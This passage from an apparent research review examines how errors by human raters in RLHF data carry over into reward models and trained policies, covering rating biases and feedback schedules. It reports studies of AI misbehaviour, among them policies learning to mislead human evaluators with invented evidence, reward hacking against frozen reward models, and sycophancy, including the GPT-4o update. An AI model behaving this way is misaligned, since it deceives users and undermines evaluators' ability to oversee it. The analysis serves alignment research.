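A reward model given both answers provides a more relevant comparison. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that a public reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF disagreed with the human choice on 26% of its pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a similar figure, about a quarter, with ten reward models. If raters independently err 16% of the time, even a perfect model of their common view will disagree with 16% of their labels. The reward model's mistakes could account for the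 rest of the 26%.

Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs, and they compared the human labels with the preferences of two versions of the reward model, one from before it learned from HH-RLHF and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both versions did, but only 34% of the time when both disagreed with it. Some of the labels that both versions disagreed with are probably mistakes, but language models can share biases, so agreement between them is not an independent check on human raters.

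The available checks detect different things:

| Check | Independent slips | Differences in taste | Errors shared by all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two raters | Lower agreement | Lower agreement | Invisible |
| Ask the same rater twice | Lower repeatability | No effect if tastes are stable | Invisible |
| Compare labels with a model trained on them | Add contradictions, along with the model's own errors | Add contradictions when opinions divide | Invisible if the model learns them |
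| Compare labels with facts or expert judgement | Visible | Visible where experts hold a different view | Visible unless the experts share them |

### Severity, central tendency and halo

Specialists in educational testing have long studied how people misuse rating scales. A severe rater scores everything low, and might give a 3 and a 5 to two answers that a lenient rater gives a 5 and a 7. Both raters prefer the second answer, so severity doesn't affect the result when one person compares the two. But when different people score the answers, a severe rater can give a good answer a lower score than a lenient rater gives a mediocre one.

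A rater with central tendency bias avoids the ends of the scale, perhaps using only 3, 4 and 5 out of 7. This makes large differences in quality look small. The bias may not affect a choice between two answers, but it does affect the results if raters also record how much better one answer is.

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of an answer influences their judgement of a specific quality. For example, a rater who dislikes an answer's rambling style may also mark it down for accuracy. Comparing answers in pairs does not remove this error, because the rater may have a better general impression of one of them.

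Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimate severity and central tendency with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Each answer has a quality and each criterion has a difficulty, since coherence may be easier to achieve than full coverage. Each rater has their own severity and a threshold for each step up the scale. Raters who avoid extreme scores have widely spaced thresholds, so an answer has to be exceptionally good before they give it a 7. If an average rater is equally likely to give an answer a 5 or a 6, then when a rater whose severity is higher by 1 gives it one of those two scores, it is a 6 only 27% of the time.

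A model that accounts for rater severity was applied to 6,312 ratings of news summaries. Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others. In the raw averages, a summarisation system trained on human-written news summaries ranked above the best system trained with human feedback, but the model's adjusted scores reversed this order. A simpler model without rater severity also reversed it, so severity can't be the only reason.

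This method needs raters to score overlapping sets of summaries. If one group scores only hard articles and another only easy ones, the model can't distinguish severe raters from poor summaries. The model also measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If all 15 overlook the same kind of factual mistake, the model attributes their high scores to the quality of the summaries.

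### Confident answers and overlooked mistakes

Researchers need an outside standard to find errors that raters share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested crowdworkers on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Another group checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, repetition or an unjustified refusal.

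Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual mistakes and misrepresentations of the text in the request lowered it much less. People may care less about accuracy, or they may not notice inaccuracy. The statistical method can't fully separate these explanations, because the error marks also came from crowdworkers. If they missed many factual mistakes, the estimated effect of a factual mistake would be too small. Raters did find factual mistakes harder to judge than refusals, with chance-adjusted agreement of 0.64 and 0.94 respectively.

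Hosking and colleagues also tested for inattention by showing some answers next to one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters gave the misplaced answer a lower score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as containing more factual mistakes and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the request, even though the instructions had told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which first impressions influenced the detailed judgements. This does little harm here, because the misplaced answer is worse anyway, but it would distort a reward built from separate scores for accuracy and relevance.

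In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write more assertively or more cautiously. The instructions could also change how many mistakes the models made, so Hosking and colleagues themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual mistakes than Hosking and colleagues found. The shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

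Crowdworkers reported more factual mistakes in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while Hosking and colleagues found fewer, so the crowdworkers were wrong about the direction of the difference. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Both comparisons exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, so checks by outsiders who didn't know the hypothesis would be stronger evidence.

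Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. Part of this correlation may be justified, since an assertive tone is appropriate when a model is likely to be right. The error counts are better evidence of a systematic error, because they show that raters trusted confident answers too much. In the earlier notation, this excess trust is a bonus b for assertiveness.

### What the reward model learns from the labels

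Raters' habits affect RLHF only if the reward model learns them. To see what a reward model had learned, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo tag the HH-RLHF answers for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, that a reward model might learn by accident. They then estimated how much each feature raised the reward, holding the other features constant and allowing for differences between prompts.

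Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless answers 0.85 lower than harmful ones. After training, it scored them 2.09 higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, an eloquent answer would still win 69% of the votes against an otherwise equal one.

We can't conclude that the HH-RLHF raters favoured eloquence by this amount. The reward model already gave eloquence a larger bonus before it saw their labels, so the bonus may be left over from earlier training. Eloquent answers may also be better in ways that the other 18 features don't capture. A stronger test changes the style but keeps the content. Revel and colleagues rewrote answers in a more positive tone, and this often worsened the reward model's disagreements with the human labels.

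The comparison before and after training separates what the labels changed from what was already there. But it measures raters only indirectly, and a reward model with 435 million parameters may miss distinctions that raters made.

### Raters who contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't express a preference. It draws on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. Others form an opinion on the spot, so their answers depend on wording or context.

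The clearest examples from Ghafouri and colleagues come from PRISM, where some raters scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which repeated scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 57% of them reflected no real preference. That percentage applies only to these cases, which were chosen for their inconsistency. PRISM raters also saw answers from several models side by side, so a greeting's score may partly depend on the other answers shown.

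It is unclear how common such contradictions are. In the main table, PRISM raters gave inconsistent scores in 19.9% of similar cases, but in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, the figure is 54.9%.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. The percentage may not apply to other prompts, because there were only three pairs and only one researcher judged whether they were equivalent.

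Contradictions like these needn't bias a reward model. If raters have no opinion about two greetings and choose at random, the gap between the greetings' fitted rewards approaches zero, which correctly reflects the raters' indifference. But the model can become biased if raters without an opinion all rely on the same irrelevant cue, such as wording or the order of the answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent raters are biased in one direction. They divided the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency score, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement of whether the prompt was harmful.

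This inconsistency score does not use repeated ratings. Language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, the score is

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's prompts

The inconsistency measure penalises careful distinctions within a theme as well as carelessness, because prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about weapons and 10 to every prompt about privacy has an inconsistency of 0. Another rater gives 90 to requests for dangerous instructions and 10 to requests for safety advice, in both themes. If each theme contains equal numbers of the two kinds of request, this rater's inconsistency is about 1, the same as for someone answering at random.

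The filter can also bias the result by selecting strict raters. Raters' inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating, so removing inconsistent raters leaves a stricter group. Prompts near the 50-point dividing line will then tend to change from harmless to harmful, even if the people removed were perfectly reliable. PluriHarms has no answer key, so we can't tell whether the stricter group is more accurate.

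The size of the effect is also uncertain. The appendix describes simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, restricting the panels to consistent raters changed 17 majority judgements, and restricting them to inconsistent raters changed 11. The total of 28 is 18.7% of the dataset's 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both simulations. If so, removing only the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the majority judgements.

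A fairer test would compare this filter with one that removes a random half of the raters, and with one that leaves the average strictness unchanged. It would also measure consistency from repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that this would add about 5% to the cost of labelling. They say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

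Asking each rater the same question repeatedly would not reveal that raters interpret the task differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can give the same answer every time, and the developer has to decide which meaning to use.

### Whether stress changes raters' judgements

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress could cause raters to make the same kind of error. Some data workers spend long periods reading violent or distressing material with little support. The hypothesis is that sustained strain leads them to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. The paper presents no data from preference raters. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it doesn't show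 that strain changes preferences between chatbot answers.

In their model, even a modest effect could matter. If a share f of votes comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by δ, that answer's total vote share rises by f · δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12, which collecting more votes would not remove.

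Shared conditions would also make the votes less informative. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and votes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the average of all their votes is only as precise as the average of about 48 independent votes. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose an audit of chatbots. They would give each model 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, then measure how quickly and strongly its answers validate the user's feelings. If the hypothesis is right, validation will be strong on distressing topics but not on neutral ones. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, and is meant only to test the measurements. GPT-4o supplied the ratings for the new comparisons in Tulu 3's preference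 training, so differences between the stages would be weak evidence about stressed people.

Even a successful audit of chatbots would leave other explanations open, because a company might deliberately train its model to be warm. Direct evidence would have to come from records of individual raters. If their preference for validating answers grew with exposure to distressing material, after controlling for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would support the hypothesis, while a stable preference would count against it. The summarisation project ran a simple check for changes in raters' preferences by including similar comparisons in most batches, and the preferences stayed roughly constant. But that check was not designed to measure stress or responses to emotional distress.

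Researchers could get stronger evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns raters to distressing or neutral material, then has everyone judge the same new comparisons. With 200 independent votes per group and an evenly divided comparison, a difference of 15 percentage points would be about three standard errors. Detecting a 3-point difference equally clearly would take about 5,000 votes per group. The experiment would need ethical review because it could harm the raters. It would also need a separate judgement of which answers actually help people in distress, since a change in raters' preferences doesn't by itself show that the new preferences are wrong.

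## Policies trained on human judgements and checked against the facts

The most direct way to test whether raters' errors carry over to a trained policy is to train a policy on real human judgements and check its answers against something other than human approval. Few experiments do this, because judgements and training are expensive and most open-ended requests have no answer key. Where a key exists, developers can often reward correct answers directly, so the harm from raters' errors is easiest to measure on the tasks that need RLHF least. A good test also needs a second policy trained in the same way on correct labels, to separate the effect of the raters' errors from the effect of the training method.

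### Higher approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to this design. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy saw a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined which answer was correct. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

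The researchers trained two policies for the reading task, one with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions and the other with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the programming policy whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The substitute reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

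Raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and had already rejected applicants who agreed with everything.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
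|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last row covers only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about a hundred for each policy. If each answer had one judge, a rise of 24 points is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

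The raters made at least as much effort after the policy was trained. On the reading task they used their full three minutes both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Yet between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after training.

The raters' written comments suggest that before training, the policy often defended a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or argued for one answer and then for the other, while after training it invented more convincing evidence and kept to one line of argument. Its programs became harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. For one problem, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the rater wrote. The starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's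 first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the answer key. Correctness then improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. Shapira and colleagues complain that most evidence on RLHF and sycophancy does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimisation algorithm, but this comparison does. It is less informative about the reading task than it looks, because a policy rewarded only for its choice of answer gets no reward for better arguments, and we would therefore expect its arguments to be unconvincing.

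### A reward model that never saw the passage

The main objection to the experiment comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage during policy training. Without the passage, a reward model can score how plausible an argument sounds, but not whether it is true.

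The policy saw little of the passage either. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut each one to its first few hundred. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question.

They reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, and again the score rose but accuracy did not. But the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting policy answered B on 88.5% of questions. A policy that always gives the same letter gets about half of the questions right, however well it argues.

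They then gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer language model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To isolate the effect of the passages, they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy was then close to chance, so most of the gain came from giving both models the full text.

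They report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this last run, but they define it as a rising score with falling accuracy. This definition excludes a score that rises while accuracy stays flat, which is close to what the original paper reported.

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's flaws were deliberate, because real raters with limited time can't check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this. The defence is also incomplete, because the raters in the study had the passage for three minutes, which is long enough to look up a quotation. The policy was trained against a reward model that could never catch an invented one, so it faced a weaker check than the raters would have provided.

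The critics did not repeat the human study, and they corrected only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. These limits seem less serious than a missing passage, but nobody has tested how much they matter. The programming reward contained no human labels, so the task shows what a policy learns from a weak check and is only indirect evidence of what it learns from a person.

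The experiment still supports a narrower finding, that when a policy learned to satisfy a judge that could not check the facts, its mistakes also became more convincing to people who could check them briefly. It does not show that ordinary RLHF, where the reward model is given the same information as the raters, has this effect.

### What raters' votes reward, and what optimisation does with it

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a preference model that a developer had used in production. They first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all were sycophantic. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked if it was sure. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even though the user said they were unsure.

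To see whether human votes could be responsible, they had GPT-4 tag 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then predicted the human choice with

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is 1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. This is a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, so each weight αᵢ is a bonus of the kind that b stood for in the flattery example. Unlike the analysis of reward-model scores by Revel and colleagues, it uses the votes directly. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

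Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The largest effect of any single feature was about six percentage points, which turns an even split into 56 to 44 and corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. At β = 0.1, a bonus of that size for agreeing with the user would raise the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 74% if the answers differed in no other way. When the user is wrong, the bonus for truthfulness favours answers that disagree, so we can't tell from these weights alone whether training will increase sycophancy.

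Sharma and colleagues optimised against the preference model used to train Claude 2, which had learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made the policy less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the policy became more likely to repeat the mistake about authorship and to give biased feedback on work the user liked or disliked. The two procedures used different starting policies and prompts, so a preference model alone does not determine whether these behaviours become more or less common.

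A separate test used 266 common misconceptions, comparing a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a truthful answer that explained the mistake. The preference model usually scored the truthful answer higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, the agreeable answer scored higher 95% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the truthful explanation overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Unlike the users in the examples, the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions.

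This was a demanding test, because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. They also measured how selection affected a policy instructed to be sycophantic. When the Claude 2 preference model chose the best of 4,096 answers on the hardest misconceptions, its choice was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this only to about 25%, because the policy did not always produce a truthful answer. Errors in the preference model therefore account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

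### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Chatbots could be sycophantic for reasons unrelated to human raters. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and later studies have placed its origin at almost every stage of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that some of the disagreement comes from measuring sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer. That count depends on both the influence of the user's claim and how firmly the model held its answer.

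They separate the two by reading the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions:

gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

Suppose one model scores its answer 3 points above the alternative, another scores its answer 1 point above, and a user's suggestion raises the alternative's score by 2 points in both. Only the second model changes its answer, although the suggestion shifted both models' scores equally. Training often makes models more confident, so a trained model can change its answer less often without being any less deferential.

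Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranging from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to released chatbots. They found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims placed in the question, more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Later training changed the size of this difference. When a user merely objected to an answer the model had already given, base models mostly kept the answer, while every later version gave way more often than its base model at every level of confidence.

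Two of the later versions had only learned to imitate written examples, before any preference training. A model can therefore give way to an objection without having learned from comparisons, though preference training may strengthen the tendency. These open recipes are also weak evidence about human raters, since one of them, Tulu 3, used AI ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

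OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The update also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

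Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward scores flattery 0.5 lower than an honest answer, and two new signals each score it 0.3 higher. With a starting share of 20% and β = 0.1, adding either signal alone leaves flattery at 3%, which a tester might well miss. Adding both signals moves the gap from −0.5 to +0.1, and flattery rises to 40%.

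Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

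The A/B test relied on users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product. A model that has learned to please users should do well on all three, so the test, like the new training signal, could miss sycophancy. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results are good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for some users. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

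The episode shows that a developer can release a model that users approve of in tests but that fails the developer's own standards. We can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI's accounts include no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. The accounts also include no figure for how much more sycophantic the updated model was.

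Thumbs-up clicks also differ from paid raters' comparisons, because the person who clicks usually wrote the prompt and may want to hear that they are right. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that we can learn much from the original experiment about training on annotators' labels.

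Whether the update failed its users as well as OpenAI's standards depends on what those users would have thought on reflection, which researchers rarely ask about. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy and concluded that current research does not evaluate how people perceive it.

### How a policy can be better than its raters

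Training on flawed judgements can also produce a policy that is right more often than the raters, because random errors mostly cancel. Suppose raters choose the correct one of two answers 60% of the time on every question. With enough votes, the fitted reward gap is 0.41 in favour of the correct answer. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers correctly 98% of the time.

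If raters are instead always right on 60% of topics and always wrong on the rest, the share of wrong labels is the same, but the trained policy is right only about 60% of the time.

Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. If a policy writes a correct program in 30% of its attempts, and the reward model reliably recognises a correct program, the attempt it picks from 16 is correct 99.7% of the time. The raters whose judgements trained the reward model need not be able to write the program themselves.

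A third possibility is that the reward model uses knowledge its raters lack. It usually starts as a language model trained on far more text than any rater has read. The votes might train it to score accuracy highly on easy questions, and this might carry over to hard ones. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 preference model selected less sycophantic answers, without any new labels, when they began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The model evidently had some information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

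In the corrected reading experiment, the policy answered 72% of questions correctly after training on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes. This shows that a reward fitted to ordinary users' preferences, with no answer key, can greatly improve accuracy when the reward model has the relevant text. As a rough comparison, raters in the original study who had the passage and three minutes judged the starting policy's answers correctly about 59% of the time. The two figures come from different experiments, and those raters did not supply the training votes, so they do not show that the policy became more accurate than its own raters. A proper test would measure the raters and the policy on the same questions and report results separately for the questions most raters get wrong.

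## How the rate and timing of feedback change the learned policy

The theory described so far assumes that raters finish all their comparisons before training begins. Developers can instead keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, but they must then decide how many to request, when to request them, and how soon to use them.

### Four meanings of "more feedback"

"More feedback" can refer to any of four quantities:

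- the total number of labels
- the feedback rate, or labels per unit of policy training
- the delay, or how much training happens before a label affects the reward model
- whether labelling continues while the policy changes

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games for 50 million steps each, in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. The schedule with the most labels had 6,800, with 500 given before the main training and 6,300 during it. The labels given during training averaged 126 per million steps. A simulated rater labelled new clips after every round, while human raters labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds.

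These experiments also used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, always spread over 50 million steps. In more than half of the games, agents performed best when trained with all 6,800 labels and recorded human play. But the total number of labels and the rate of labeling changed together, so we can't tell which mattered. We also can't tell whether delay or content explains any difference in results between human and simulated raters, because their labels differed in both.

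### Why a changing policy needs new labels

Training makes some responses common that were rare when the raters made their comparisons. In the earlier example, the starting policy gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times. That answer has a true reward of −2 but a fitted reward of 6, while ordinary answers have 0 for both. Only comparisons between the bad answer and an ordinary one can correct this error. The table shows how many such comparisons a developer would get by drawing 1,000 pairs from the optimal policy at each strength of optimisation.

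| KL penalty β | Share of bad answers | Useful comparisons per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 75 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 109 |
| 0.4 | 99.7% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 99.998% | 0.04 |

At β = 1, about 66 of the 75 useful votes would go to the ordinary answer. A reward model refitted to these votes would score the bad answer about 2 below the ordinary one instead of 6 above it. Retraining the starting policy on this corrected reward would reduce the bad answer to about one in 74,000 answers.

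The last two rows show that labels can also come too late. Once the policy gives the bad answer almost every time, raters mostly compare two bad answers, so their labels provide little information about how a bad answer compares with an ordinary one. A developer can avoid this by collecting labels before the policy reaches that point, or by pairing the policy's new answers with answers from the starting policy.

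### Labels at the start or throughout training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested whether labelling has to continue throughout training. Their agents learned video games and simulated robot tasks from comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds. In one version, they gathered all the labels at the beginning of training, and in another they gathered a similar number throughout. The robot tasks used 700 simulated labels and the games about 5,500.

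Collecting labels only at the start gave poor results. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, which came from an untrained policy. The coverage problem is extreme here because an untrained game player differs much more from its trained successor than a tuned language model does from its own.

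Ibarz and colleagues tested the same idea by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) they did much worse. The agents found behaviour that the frozen model overrated, so the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

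This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the frozen models had already learned from a full set of labels. When labelling continued, raters could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. The score still sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. But Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models.

Both teams asked for fewer labels as training went on. In the games, the labelling rate after T steps was roughly proportional to

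5 million / (T + 5 million)

The labelling rate halves after 5 million steps and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 45 million. Over a run of 50 million steps, half of the labels collected during training arrive in the first 12 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model early on, but also enough later labels to correct it as the agent reached new situations. In the games, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would have enough influence. Neither paper compared the declining rate with a constant one.

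Real raters labelled at an uneven rate. In most games, human labels performed about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest possible reasons including rater mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and uneven labelling that concentrated on a narrow range of situations. A thousand labels collected in one burst all apply to the behaviour of nearly the same policy. In one robot task, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule, though this was a single run.

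Human labels also had advantages unrelated to timing. On a task with a four-legged robot, training with human labels worked significantly better than training with simulated ones, apparently because people were asked to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped the agent learn a manoeuvre that it rarely completed by chance.

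### Asking early, late or at a constant rate

Lee and colleagues compared three feedback schedules in the B-Pref benchmark, each with the same total number of questions. One kept the number per session constant, one decreased it roughly in proportion to T/(t + T), and one increased it roughly in proportion to (T + t)/T, where t is the current step and T sets how fast the rate changes. They found no big gain from changing the rate in most tasks, and they describe the decreasing and increasing schedules as less effective than the constant one.

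B-Pref seems to have tested a gentler decline in the question rate than earlier researchers used in their video-game experiments, where the rate fell to 9% of its initial value. B-Pref's decreasing schedule began with twice as many questions per session as the constant one, so it would use up the same total by about t = 2.5T, when the rate would still be 29% of its initial value. The formula reaches a tenth of the initial rate at t = 9T, but the experiment probably did not go that far.

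The learning method may also have made the schedule less important. Before requesting comparisons, the agent explored to produce varied behaviour, so the first comparisons were more informative than comparisons of random movement would have been. After each update to the reward model, the method rescored all of the agent's past experience, so a late correction could still change what the agent learned from old behaviour. The simulated rater made no errors, so these results do not show which schedule works best when the rater makes mistakes.

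Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) introduce a more recent method, R4, in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. R4 collects more feedback at the start and learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" or "good" for single clips, instead of comparisons. They expect early ratings to reduce the influence of the reward model's random initial weights. Collecting ratings less often later gives the agent more time to adapt to each new version of the reward. In tests with simulated ratings, R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods in three of six robot tasks and reached higher returns than all of them in four.

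The declining schedule was probably not the main reason for this. R4 did about as well in two of three tasks without either the schedule or its special way of choosing clips. Either one alone was enough to maintain its performance, and using both improved it slightly. When Kharyal and colleagues gave the declining schedule to the rival methods, those methods performed about the same or worse.

The two papers do not show whether a declining schedule is better than a constant one. B-Pref's comparison changed only the schedule, but it covered one learning method and a perfect rater. R4 differs from the methods it was compared with in the form of feedback, the loss and the choice of clips, as well as the schedule. The same label budget also represents different amounts of viewing, because a rater watches two clips to make a comparison and only one to give a rating. R4's study with eight human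 participants collected ratings before policy training, so it provides no evidence about schedules. A better test would run the same method with several schedules and the same total number of labels, using raters who make mistakes. For now, the evidence that labelling should continue during training is much stronger than the evidence for any particular schedule.

### People who give feedback live

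In the experiments above, the software stored each clip with its label, so a late label still referred to the right behaviour. When a person watches an agent and reacts in real time, the learner must infer which action each reaction refers to. People's standards can also change as the agent improves.

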